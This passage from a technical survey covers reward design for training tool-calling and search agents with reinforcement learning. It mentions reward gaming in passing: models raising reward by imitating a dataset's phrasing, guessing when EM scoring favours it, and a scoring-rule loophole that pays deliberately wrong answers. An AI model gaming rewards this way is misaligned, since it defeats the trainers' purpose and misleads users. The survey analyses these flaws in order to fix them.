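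It is less clear that the gating itself helps. Without the curriculum, the gated reward beat ToolRL by only 2.35 points on API-Bank. The percentages imply a test of 597 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The gated reward also differs from ToolRL in its weights, its treatment of extra calls and its all-or-nothing score for values, and Liu and colleagues did not test the same reward without the gates.

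They tested how much each level contributes. With the curriculum, a reward for function names alone reached 64.15% on API-Bank, not far above the untrained model's 62.48%. Adding argument names raised the score to 69.51%, and adding values raised it to 72.19%. Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit only for the parts that add least, which may explain why they saw no benefit from it.

Credit for the tool name can still matter when choosing the tool is the hard part. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes agents whose calls run in live environments. In pilot runs, choosing the right tool was the main obstacle early in training. In a later experiment, removing a bonus for tool names lowered the aggregate score on three benchmarks by about nine points.

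Other designs keep exact match as one term among several. *R2IF* (2026) gives a binary exact-match term a weight of 3 so that the softer terms don't dominate training. *CorrGRPO* (2026) changes how GRPO combines several rewards, and reports that the share of fully correct calls rose from 63.38% to 67.61% for a 7B model and by 1.4 points for two others. These percentages are all multiples of 1/71, so the gains could be as few as three test examples for the 7B model and one for each of the others.

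### Imitation or reinforcement learning

A model can also be trained to imitate the reference call, which takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Tool-N1 (Zhang et al., 2025) and ToolRL (Qian et al., 2025) both found that imitation worked worse, but their evidence was limited. Using the same 5,518 examples for both methods, Tool-N1 measured a gap of only half a point, 82.71% for imitation against 83.24% for reinforcement learning. ToolRL measured a much larger gap for its 7B model, 36.53% against 58.38%, but the model scored 41.97% before any training, so something about the imitation training probably damaged it.

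Laskar and colleagues compared the two approaches more systematically. They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 32B, on xLAM, ToolACE, a third dataset called Glaive, or a mixture of all three. For imitation they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with the weighted reward. They also tried combining the two, with half the examples for imitation and the other half for GRPO. They tested the models by exact match with the reference calls.

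When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, imitation did best in 15 of 18 cases, GRPO in two, and the two combined in one. On xLAM, the 0.6B model improved from 66.0% to 85.6% with imitation and to 79.2% with GRPO.

On other datasets, Laskar and colleagues count 29 wins for GRPO and 19 for imitation in 54 cases, with GRPO ahead by less than one point on average. But in 18 of these cases, the model was trained on the mixture, which includes examples from the test dataset. In the other 36, GRPO alone did best in 25 and imitation in eight, and GRPO's average advantage was 1.4 points.

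That average includes some large failures. After GRPO training on ToolACE, the 4B model scored 41.4% on xLAM, compared with 75.5% after imitation and 76.6% with no training. The 0.6B and 32B models also did much worse with GRPO than with imitation. It seems unlikely that these models learned to refuse too often from the 56% of ToolACE examples that need no call. The share in Glaive is 73%, and models trained on it with GRPO scored 71–79% on xLAM.

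LoRA may account for much of imitation's success within a dataset. For the 4B model, Laskar and colleagues also tried imitation that updates all the weights, as their GRPO runs apparently did:

| Training of the 4B model | xLAM | ToolACE | Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with LoRA | 88.0 | 30.4 | 47.6 |
| Imitation, all weights | 80.4 | 22.8 | 44.1 |
| GRPO | 83.3 | 25.5 | 46.1 |

GRPO beat full imitation on all three datasets, so a fairer comparison would also use LoRA for GRPO. The study also doesn't help to decide between Tool-N1 and ToolRL, because Laskar and colleagues report no results with a Tool-N1-style binary reward, although their code has a switch for it.

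### One reference call among many

All these rewards treat the reference as the only right call, though ToolRL and the later designs give partial credit to calls that resemble it. This is reasonable for a currency code, but much less so for a search query or the text of an e-mail, which can be written in many equally good ways. A model that learns to imitate a dataset's phrasing will earn a higher reward without becoming more useful, and imitation could also raise its test score if the test comes from the same dataset.

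One remedy is to give partial credit for inexact matches. *STAR* (Ni, Pu and colleagues, 2026) scores text arguments by their word overlap with the reference. An imitation-trained 0.6B model scored 47.59% on BFCL V3. Training it further with STAR's reward raised the score to 50.41%, while using ToolRL's reward instead gave 47.35%. But word overlap doesn't measure whether two values mean the same thing. "Flight on 12 May" and "flight on 13 May" share most of their words but give different dates.

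*PivotRL* (2026) instead gives a reward of 1 to any action that a checker accepts as equivalent to the recorded one. The checker is a set of rules or a judge model, depending on the task. The paper also tests exact match on recorded turns, using a 30B model and τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The untrained model scored 44.35%, imitation 58.44%, reinforcement learning with exact match 57.34%, and the full method 63.81%. Besides using the checker, the full method selects turns on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because on 71% of randomly chosen turns every attempt received the same reward. In an ablation, the full gain required both changes.

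The reference can also be wrong. *Switchcraft* (2026) examined ConFETTI, a dataset of 506 conversational tool calls, and found references with the wrong function or with values that didn't fit the conversation. GPT-5 flagged suspicious entries and a person reviewed them. Training on an uncorrected error would penalise the model for making the right call.

Because training uses recorded histories, the model also gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. ToolRL's 7B model solved only 18% of the multi-turn tasks in BFCL V3, and the smaller models solved less than 4%. Some of the skill carries over to longer episodes. When Qian and colleagues gave their trained 3B model a web search tool, it answered 60.0% of the Bamboogle questions, compared with 52.0% before training, a difference of ten questions.

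Running the calls during training solves only part of the problem. *Synthesize and Reward* gives a call with the right name but wrong parameters about a third of the validity score, and a well-formed call that fails when it runs about two thirds. This catches calls that don't work, but a call that mistakenly requests the Paris forecast in Fahrenheit runs without an error. Detecting that mistake requires a reference call or a check on the result of the whole episode, such as the final state of a database.

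## Tool-using agents graded on the final state of a database

A customer-service agent that exchanges a pair of shoes has to look up the customer, retrieve the order, find the replacement and then change the order. A program can grade the episode by inspecting the shop's database after the agent finishes. The episode succeeds if the database is in the state that a correct exchange would leave, whatever calls the agent made. Matching every call to a reference would penalise an agent that made the same lookups in a different order.

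Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, define the distance between the database $s$ that the agent leaves and the target $s^*$ as the number of rows that occur in only one of them, added up over all tables $T$:

$$\text{DIFF}(s, s^*) = \sum_{T} \left|\text{rows}(T, s) \,\triangle\, \text{rows}(T, s^*)\right|$$

The comparison leaves out timestamps and automatically assigned IDs. One row with a wrong shoe size adds 2 to the distance, because the wrong row is in one database and the right row is in the other. The episode counts as a success only if the distance is 0.

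Checking the final state of the database doesn't cover actions that leave it unchanged, such as lookups and messages to the customer. *EnvFactory* (2026) therefore combines this check with a match on the sequence of calls and a penalty for long sequences. The check also gives only one score for the whole chain of calls. But a program can compare the database with its target after every turn to measure partial progress and identify which turn produced it.

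### The same credit on different turns

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the turns that make progress should get the credit. The experiment used retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer. For each of five seeds, an untrained Qwen3-14B model generated one batch of 48 episodes, six for each of eight tasks. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model with each reward, using a single GRPO update on that same batch.

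The binary arm of the experiment scores an episode 1 if the final database is right and 0 otherwise. The dense arms use the share of the required database changes that the agent made. From these scores GRPO computes an advantage $A_i$ for each episode. The uniform arm gives this advantage to every turn, as GRPO normally does, while the per-turn arm divides it in proportion to the progress $\Delta S_t$ made in each turn:

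$$a_t^{\text{uniform}} = A_i, \qquad a_t^{\text{per turn}} = A_i\, \frac{\max(0, \Delta S_t)}{\sum_k \max(0, \Delta S_k)}$$

The shuffled arm moves the per-turn shares to random turns. The three-level arm is like the uniform one, but rounds the episode's score to 0, 0.5 or 1.

The main test metric is the share of database fields needing a change that end up with the right value, averaged over 19 new tasks with four attempts each:

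| Arm | Turns that get credit | Correct fields | Change from untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 0.522 | |
| Binary | all | 0.484 | −0.038 |
| Uniform | all | 0.563 | +0.041 |
| Three-level | all | 0.560 | +0.038 |
| Per turn | those that made progress | 0.510 | −0.012 |
| Shuffled (four seeds) | random | 0.513 | −0.016 |

Partial credit helped when every turn received it, and three levels of credit were enough. It helped partly because it left fewer groups in which every reward was the same. Rewards differed within about 65% of groups in the binary arm, compared with 90% in the dense arms.

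The results are similar for official task success, which requires the whole database to be correct. The untrained model succeeded in 36.7% of attempts, the uniform arm in 40.3% and the per-turn arm in 34.0%. The binary arm was 5.2 points below the uniform arm and slightly below the untrained model. The uniform arm's 3.6-point gain came from three of the five seeds, and the other two did no better than the untrained model.

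These differences are small for such a noisy test. When Zhou and colleagues retested four of the trained models, the models' scores for correct fields changed by −0.042 to +0.159. Zhou and colleagues therefore compare arms only within the same round of testing. This cancels noise that affects all arms equally, but not random variation between individual attempts.

### Concentrated credit and the shuffled control

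Zhou and colleagues attribute the per-turn arm's poor result to how little of the agent's progress shows up in the database. In 98% of episodes, all the measured progress fell on the turn that wrote the final change. Successful episodes needed five to eight tool calls, and the last call depended on the earlier ones. Of 76 identifiers that the final writes used, such as order and product numbers, 72 did not appear in the user's instructions, so the agent had to look them up. The per-turn arm credits the final write but none of the lookups that made it possible.

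The shuffled arm tests whether the harm comes from picking the wrong turn, which a better measure of progress could fix. It concentrates the same amount of credit on the same number of turns, but chooses them at random. If the choice of turn mattered much, random turns should do worse. On the four seeds that both arms share, they did slightly better, by 0.014. Zhou and colleagues conclude that concentrating the credit causes the harm, whichever turns receive it.

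The control is too imprecise to settle this on τ²-bench, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to +0.10 and the deficit to be explained is only 0.053. A repeat on the multi-turn tasks of BFCL V3, with Qwen3-8B and eight seeds, gives better evidence. Compared with uniform credit, task success was 3.6 points lower with per-turn credit and 3.4 points lower with shuffled credit.

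The uniform arm also hands out more credit in total, since every turn gets the full advantage. On τ²-bench a cap on the size of updates evened this out. To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues trained ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-calling model based on Llama, on BFCL V3 with 20 seeds. Every arm in this table divides a single advantage among the turns it credits, and the baseline is the ordinary uniform arm:

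| Turns that share the credit | Success compared with uniform, in points |
|---|---|
| One turn | −8.1 |
| About three turns whose effects the checker can see | −5.0 |
| The same number of random turns | −3.6 |
| All tool calls | −2.3 |
| All turns | −3.3 |

With total credit held equal, dividing it among all turns improved performance by 4.8 points over concentrating it on one turn. The ordinary uniform arm also assigned more total credit, which added another 3.3 points, so dividing the credit accounts for only part of that arm's advantage.

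The result for random turns fits this explanation less well, because crediting random turns worked almost as well as crediting all turns. This is probably because the random turns differ from one episode to the next, so over many episodes every kind of turn gets some credit, including the lookups. Credit for visible progress misses the lookups every time. The shuffled arm is therefore closer to a noisy version of uniform credit than to credit that never reaches most of the chain.

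Per-turn progress can still be useful if earlier turns also get credit for it. Zhou and colleagues gave each turn credit in proportion to all the progress from that turn onwards, much as IGPO sums later rewards. With Qwen3-8B and five seeds on BFCL V3, this had the highest success rate of eight arms, 4.5 points above crediting only the visible steps. Its 2.5-point lead over an even split among all turns could be due to chance.

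In a small simulation, they also varied the share of necessary steps that the checker could verify. Credit for individual steps beat uniform credit only when this share exceeded about 80%. They estimate that it is about 15% on τ²-bench and 40% on BFCL V3. Checking only the database can't verify that the agent made a necessary lookup, because lookups don't change the database.

The experiments with real models each cover only one training update, so they don't show what happens over a full run. They also need a model that can already complete the chain fairly often. With a 4B model that completed it in only 24% of episodes, the choice of reward made no measurable difference.

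### Full training runs

The binary reward does not perform poorly in every longer run. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained a 30B model on airline tasks from an earlier version of the same benchmark. With an outcome reward alone, success on new tasks rose from 58.0% to 68.0% after 60 steps. A run with added rewards for each turn ended at 54.0%, below the untrained model.

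Those rewards gave 1 for a call that matched the reference, 0.3 for any lookup and 0.1 for any other change to the database. Lookups were equally common in successful and failed episodes, so rewarding them did not favour success. The other changes were more common in failures. Modecrua and colleagues reduced the reward for lookups to 0 and the reward for other changes to -0.1, which brought the model to 69.5%. This result is consistent with the case for crediting lookups, because in their method the final outcome still contributes to the advantage of every turn.

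The per-turn rewards caused at most part of the 14-point gap. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of it to a lower learning rate in that run. The runs also differed in length, and a separate outcome-only run with plain GRPO had fallen to 54.0% by step 480.

Zeng and colleagues use per-turn progress more cautiously. Every turn keeps its ordinary GRPO advantage, with a deduction only if a call moves the database away from its target or breaks one of the shop's rules. Progress earns no bonus, so the credit for a success stays spread over the whole episode. Their 32B model reached 79.5% on τ²-bench, compared with 77.5% for a version trained only by imitation. At 8B, the scores were 71.8% and 72.1%, respectively. Without a reinforcement-learning run that omits the deductions, these results don't show whether the deductions helped.

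### Exact progress in long tasks

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that work on files through a command line. One task is to build a clean sales database from six months of messy retail data. Agents so rarely succeed completely at tasks this long that a binary reward produces mostly uniform groups. *T1* (2026) describes the same problem with terminal agents and rewards them for the number of final checks they pass.

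Hu and colleagues measure progress more finely by building each task backwards:

1. A program generates a complete, correct set of data, which the agent never sees.
2. It writes the data to files and damages them in recorded ways, for example by duplicating or deleting records.
3. It lists the stages of the repair and which stages depend on which.

Because the program knows the correct data, it can score the agent's files at every stage without a judge model. If stage $v$ has weight $w_v$, the total progress in state $s$ is

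$$\Phi(s) = \sum_v w_v\, \tilde{c}_v(s)$$

where $\tilde{c}_v$ is the lowest score among the stage itself and all the stages it depends on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the table layout, the sales records and the monthly totals have weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and that each depends on the one before. If they score 1, 0.5 and 0.9, the totals count as only 0.5 because they rest on faulty records. Progress is then 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.65.

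The reward for an episode that ends in state $s_T$ is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

A pass receives a reward of 1.25, and a failure receives at most 0.25. During training, each turn gets credit for the change in progress it causes and for all later rewards, including the reward for a final pass. A turn that only inspects files can still receive credit for a later repair.

Unlike potential-based shaping, this reward changes the goal. An agent that never passes but always comes close to finishing earns almost 0.25 on average, while one that passes 15% of the time and otherwise makes no progress earns 0.19. Hu and colleagues accept this because removing the progress term at the end would give all failures the same reward again. They calculate that the reward can favour the less successful agent only if the two agents' success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

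One test of how much signal the progress measure adds used 12 versions of the retail task, with a group of eight episodes on each version from both an untrained and a trained 27B model. None of the 192 episodes passed, so a binary reward would have been identical within each of the 24 groups, but progress varied within all of them. In one episode the agent built the complete database but ran out of tokens before submitting it, so it earned full progress but no reward for passing.

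To test the reward itself, Hu and colleagues trained a 9B model on the same tasks with and without the progress term. The test was 18 long computing and mathematics tasks from *Agents' Last Exam*, with five attempts at each:

| 9B model | Average score | Attempts that fully solved the task | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | |
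| Binary reward | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| Progress reward | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |

The clearest benefit is that training requires less generation. Hu and colleagues discard groups whose attempts all receive the same reward and generate new ones, which happens far more often with the binary reward. The gain in complete solutions is tiny, at about one more success in 90 attempts and one more task solved at least once. Another version gave a reward at every turn equal to the current level of progress, without passing credit back to earlier turns. It had the same average score of 0.29 but solved no more than the untrained model.

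A 27B model gained more, with its average score rising from 0.33 to 0.40 and the number of tasks it solved at least once rising from three to five. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also solve five tasks at least once, but they solve 28% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 16% for the trained 27B model. The 27B model's success rate also rose from 4% to 10% on 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks. Hu and colleagues report that the progress reward's advantage over the binary one is even larger at 27B, but they give test scores for that comparison only at 9B, so it is unclear how much of the 27B model's gains comes from the progress term and how much from the new training tasks.

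### Better recovery, but not better individual steps

Success rates don't show which skill an agent has gained. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* by varying how many attempts and turns the agent gets, and by comparing single actions. They trained 4B and 8B Qwen3 models on four kinds of task: tool calls (BFCL V3), database queries (InterCode-SQL), programs that the agent revises after seeing test results (DeepCoder-MT), and a simple grid puzzle (FrozenLake).

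Their main measure, Pass@(K,T), is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds when each attempt may take at most $T$ turns. With the full number of turns, the trained models beat the untrained ones however many attempts they got, up to 128. The advantage shrank or disappeared when turns were scarce. The table shows the 4B model's success rates in percent with eight attempts. It includes BudgetMix, a training method described below:

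| Task | Turns allowed | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL V3 | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| | 100% | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| | 100% | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| FrozenLake | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |

Some BFCL and FrozenLake tasks cannot be completed in so few turns, but Zhu and colleagues calculated the highest scores possible under that limit and found that both models scored well below them.

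They then put the trained and untrained models in the same situations and compared 16 possible next actions from each. They could do this on only two tasks. For the grid puzzle, they calculated the exact value of every move, and for programming, they counted how many tests the next version of the program passed. The trained model did better in 42.8% of puzzle situations and 46.8% of programming situations. The programming measure is imperfect because a version that fails more tests may still reveal what is wrong.

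After a mistake, the result was reversed. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a bad move or damaged the program, the trained model chose the better action in about two thirds of cases. It solved 51.3% of the puzzles from such positions, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model. On BFCL, they collected 191 conversations that had just reached a faulty tool call. The trained model corrected 41.4% of these calls with its next action, and the untrained model corrected 27.2%.

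This pattern is unsurprising when the reward depends only on the final state, because an agent that cancels the wrong order, restores it and then cancels the right one gets the same reward as an agent that cancels the right order at once. When an action can't be undone, such as a payment, learning to recover is less useful than learning to avoid the mistake. Zeng and colleagues address this by deducting reward for a harmful change even if the episode ends well.

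Zhu and colleagues also tested methods that assign credit in more detail. On FrozenLake, using exact values for each move made the agent much more reliable when it had few turns, and so did GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state. On BFCL, where no exact values exist, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as plain GRPO when the agent had few turns.

BudgetMix keeps the reward the same and varies the number of turns. For each group of episodes, it draws a limit between 10% and 100% of the maximum and tells the model how many turns remain. A tight limit allows few retries, so early mistakes do more harm. Averaged over all four tasks, both model sizes and three algorithms, success rose by 7.5 points when agents were allowed a quarter of the maximum turns and by about one point when they were allowed all of them. On the programming task, ordinary training had lowered the average quality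 of single actions by 0.097 while raising the reward for whole episodes. With BudgetMix, that quality held steady or improved slightly.

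## Penalties for needless searches and wrong guesses

A right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on the number of searches, so an agent that finds the answer with one search earns no more than an agent that takes five. It also gives 0 both to an invented answer and to an honest "I don't know". Several groups have added a reward term to address one of these problems, but the simplest versions tend to make the agent give up on searching or on answering.

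### Searches the agent did not need

In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often two trained 7B agents, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, searched for things they already knew. They split the agents' episodes on four multi-hop test sets into steps and, at each search, had the same model answer its own query from memory and the text so far. Search-R1 could have avoided 27.7% of its search steps, and R1-Searcher 20.2%. Failing to search when they needed to was at least as common. In steps without a search, Search-R1 produced wrong information 34% of the time and R1-Searcher 63%, so simply searching less would not have made either agent better.

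Their remedy, β-GRPO, relies on the model's confidence in its queries. It takes the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in its search queries, and rewards a correct answer only if this probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \mathbb{1}\Big[\min_{t \,\in\, \text{queries}} \pi(y_t) > \beta\Big]$$

An episode without a search only has to end in a correct answer. Wu and colleagues continued training a 3B Search-R1 model with the threshold $\beta = 0.4$. Its average EM was 0.344, compared with 0.309 after the same training without the threshold. But needless searches fell only from 21.1% to 19.9% of search steps, while errors in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. The method mostly reduced failures to search when needed, probably because a model can be very sure how to word a query that it doesn't need. It also requires a model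 that can already search, since a model trained with the threshold from the start did not learn to search effectively.

### Why a flat charge backfires

One way to discourage needless searches is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every search. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this and got lower accuracy than with no penalty. The number of searches dropped sharply, and training collapsed at around step 250. The paper points out that a fixed penalty also applies to searches the agent needs.

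GRPO makes this worse because, as with a small format bonus, it magnifies any difference in reward between episodes that would otherwise tie. Suppose five episodes all fail on a hard question, four after three searches each and one without searching. Even a penalty of 0.01 per search then gives the episode without searches the same advantage it would get for being the only correct one. Until the agent can answer such questions, the penalty is the only training signal from these groups.

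A fixed list of questions that need no search wouldn't solve the problem either, because the questions that belong on it change during training. In one of Tang and colleagues' runs, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

### Charging only for searches beyond the minimum

SAAS therefore tests each question with the current model. It generates four episodes with the search engine switched off and four with it on, and then sorts the question into one of three groups:

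- If at least two of the four episodes without search are right, the question needs no search.
- If none of them is right but at least one episode with search is, the question needs search.
- In all other cases, the need for search is unclear.

With $N$ searches in an episode, and $N_{\min}$ as the fewest searches in any correct episode with search on the same question, the reward is

$$R = \text{F1} + \mathbb{1}[\text{F1} = 1]\, R_{\text{search}}, \qquad R_{\text{search}} = \begin{cases} -0.05\,N & \text{no search needed} \\ -0.05\,\max(0,\, N - N_{\min}) & \text{search needed} \\ 0 & \text{unclear} \end{cases}$$

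The search penalty applies only when $\text{F1} = 1$, so the model can't improve its reward on a hard question by giving up early. But on a question that needs no search, a fully correct answer after five searches earns 0.75, less than the 0.8 earned by a partly correct answer with an F1 of 0.8.

A penalty of 0.05 is small, but it can have a large effect when every answer in a group is right, as can GiGPO's 5% discount. Tang and colleagues therefore train on F1 alone until the validation score stops improving, and only then add the penalty.

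They compared SAAS with GRPO trained on F1 alone. Averages over the seven usual test sets, with a judge model deciding which answers were correct, were:

| Model | Accuracy, F1 only | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, F1 only | Searches, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.5% | 45.8% | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.6% | 52.8% | 2.21 | 1.25 |

Cutting searches by half or two thirds lowered accuracy by about one point on average, but the drop varied by dataset. The 7B model lost no accuracy on TriviaQA, where one fact is enough, but lost 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue. Every MuSiQue question links at least two facts, yet the model ran only 1.3 searches on average, so some of the searches it skipped were probably useful.

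Lucky guesses may be part of the reason. A model that answers a yes/no question at random has a 69% chance (11/16) of getting at least two of four attempts right, so SAAS would usually classify the question as needing no search and penalize every search. However, raising the threshold to three or four correct attempts lowered the 3B model's accuracy to 43.7% and 43.0%, respectively.

The timing of the penalty mattered more. When Tang and colleagues applied it from the start, the 3B model's accuracy fell to 40.9%, and the model averaged 0.95 searches per question. When they sorted the questions only once, before training, accuracy fell to 42.8%.

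*AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point in an episode where the agent could have stopped searching. After each search, the model gives an interim answer. If the first correct one comes after search $t_c$, each of the first $t_c$ searches receives a reward of about $0.4/t_c - 0.05$, and each later search receives $-0.1$. The rewards for the first $t_c$ searches add up to about $0.4 - 0.05\,t_c$, so the total is slightly higher when the agent needs fewer searches. If no interim answer is correct, every search receives 0.025, so that failed episodes don't teach the agent to stop searching.

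With a 7B model, AutoSearch averaged 48.0% exact match (EM) and 1.27 searches across six test sets, compared with 46.8% and 2.36 for Search-R1. AutoSearch also rewards searches that improve the interim answer, so the search penalty alone may not explain why accuracy rose with AutoSearch but fell slightly with SAAS.

### A judge for each tool call

An agent may also call a tool because of an irrelevant feature of the prompt. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this fault in a 7B model. They trained it with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which call for web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which call for a Python interpreter. In each run, they added the same irrelevant text, such as a tag resembling a web-index entry, to every factual question, then tested the model on mathematics problems containing that text. Adding the web-index tag to problems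 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised the model's search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%.

A reward for the final answer does little to prevent this, because the model can ignore the search results and still solve the problem. Yang and colleagues therefore had a judge model, GPT-5 Nano, decide whether each call was necessary, and charged 0.5 for each one that wasn't:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unneeded calls})$$

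Two unneeded calls therefore cancel a correct answer. On problems that included the irrelevant text, the results were:

| Added text | Test set | Search rate, no charge | Search rate, with charge | Accuracy, no charge | Accuracy, with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | DeepMath | 22.6% | 0.0% | 53.4% | 55.2% |
| | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.2% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Instruction to use answer tags | DeepMath | 23.4% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 55.2% |
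| | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.3% | 81.6% | 91.8% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 0.2% | 56.4% | 58.6% |
| | GSM8K | 21.3% | 0.1% | 86.4% | 92.0% |

The penalty removed the searches without lowering accuracy, but mathematics problems are an easy case because they almost never need a search. Yang and colleagues report no results on factual questions for the models trained with the penalty, so it is unclear whether these models still search when they should. Each run also used a single seed and only 30 training steps.

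The judge is instructed to decide whether "a competent model" could answer without the tool. This standard could be unreliable for factual questions, because a large model may have learned many facts that a 7B model hasn't. SAAS avoids this mismatch by testing the model being trained. The judge also receives only the question and the call, not the earlier results, so it can't determine when the agent already has enough evidence.

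The fault was weaker under some conditions. Adding text that suggested program code to the mathematics problems did not produce a comparable rise in Python calls on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to search well during training but making little progress in mathematics. The effect of the answer-tag instruction largely disappeared when no more than 70% of the training questions with that instruction were factual.

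### When a guess pays

Under EM, a guess earns on average its chance of being right, and "I don't know" earns 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is the better choice. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, saw the likely effect in a small test with 80 questions. They told two models to admit when they couldn't solve a question. The untrained Qwen2.5 7B model did so on about 19% of questions, and the *ReSearch* agent, trained from the same model on F1, did so on less than 4%. This is the opposite of the collapse under F1, in which the agents gave no answer because they never finished.

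Access to a search engine can have a similar effect without any further training. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models declined to answer 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%.

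The simplest way to make honesty pay is to separate abstentions from errors. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 50%. If abstaining earns $a$ instead of 0, guessing pays when $p > (1+a)/2$.

GRPO keeps this threshold, because an abstention gets a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. In a group of five episodes with one right answer, three wrong ones and an abstention, the mean reward is −0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8. The right answer therefore gets an advantage of 1.75, each wrong one −0.75 and the abstention +0.5. With a right-or-wrong reward, the abstention would get the same negative advantage as the wrong answers.

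Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and also tested on three other sets. Their models answered from retrieved passages and did not run their own searches. For Llama 3.1 8B, the percentages were:

| Test set | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | right or wrong | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| | three-way | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| MuSiQue | right or wrong | 26.1 | 73.7 | 0.2 |
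| | three-way | 15.0 | 15.9 | 69.1 |
| Average of four | right or wrong | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| | three-way | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

On CRAG, the three-way reward halved the errors and lowered accuracy by under four points. On MuSiQue, it removed nearly four fifths of the errors but also more than 40% of the right answers. This is roughly the result to expect from the reward on questions where most guesses are wrong. Whether losing those right answers is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

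The same is true of the reward for abstaining. Wei and colleagues trained with three values of $a$ and tested on CRAG:

| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The models shifted in the direction expected from the thresholds. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but their main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with +0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2.

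### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can instead always answer and say how sure it is, which leaves the choice of threshold to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and earns

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \left(q - \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\right)^2$$

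The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

One might worry that the model could do well by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The average reward rules this out. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, it simplifies to

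$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The expected reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability, $q = p$. It is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove a similar result for other bounded scoring rules. The result does not hold for the logarithmic score, which is unbounded. Under that score, an answer with $p = 0.5$ and an honest confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

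They trained a 7B base model on HotpotQA questions that came with eight paragraphs, often with some or all of the evidence missing. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
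| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

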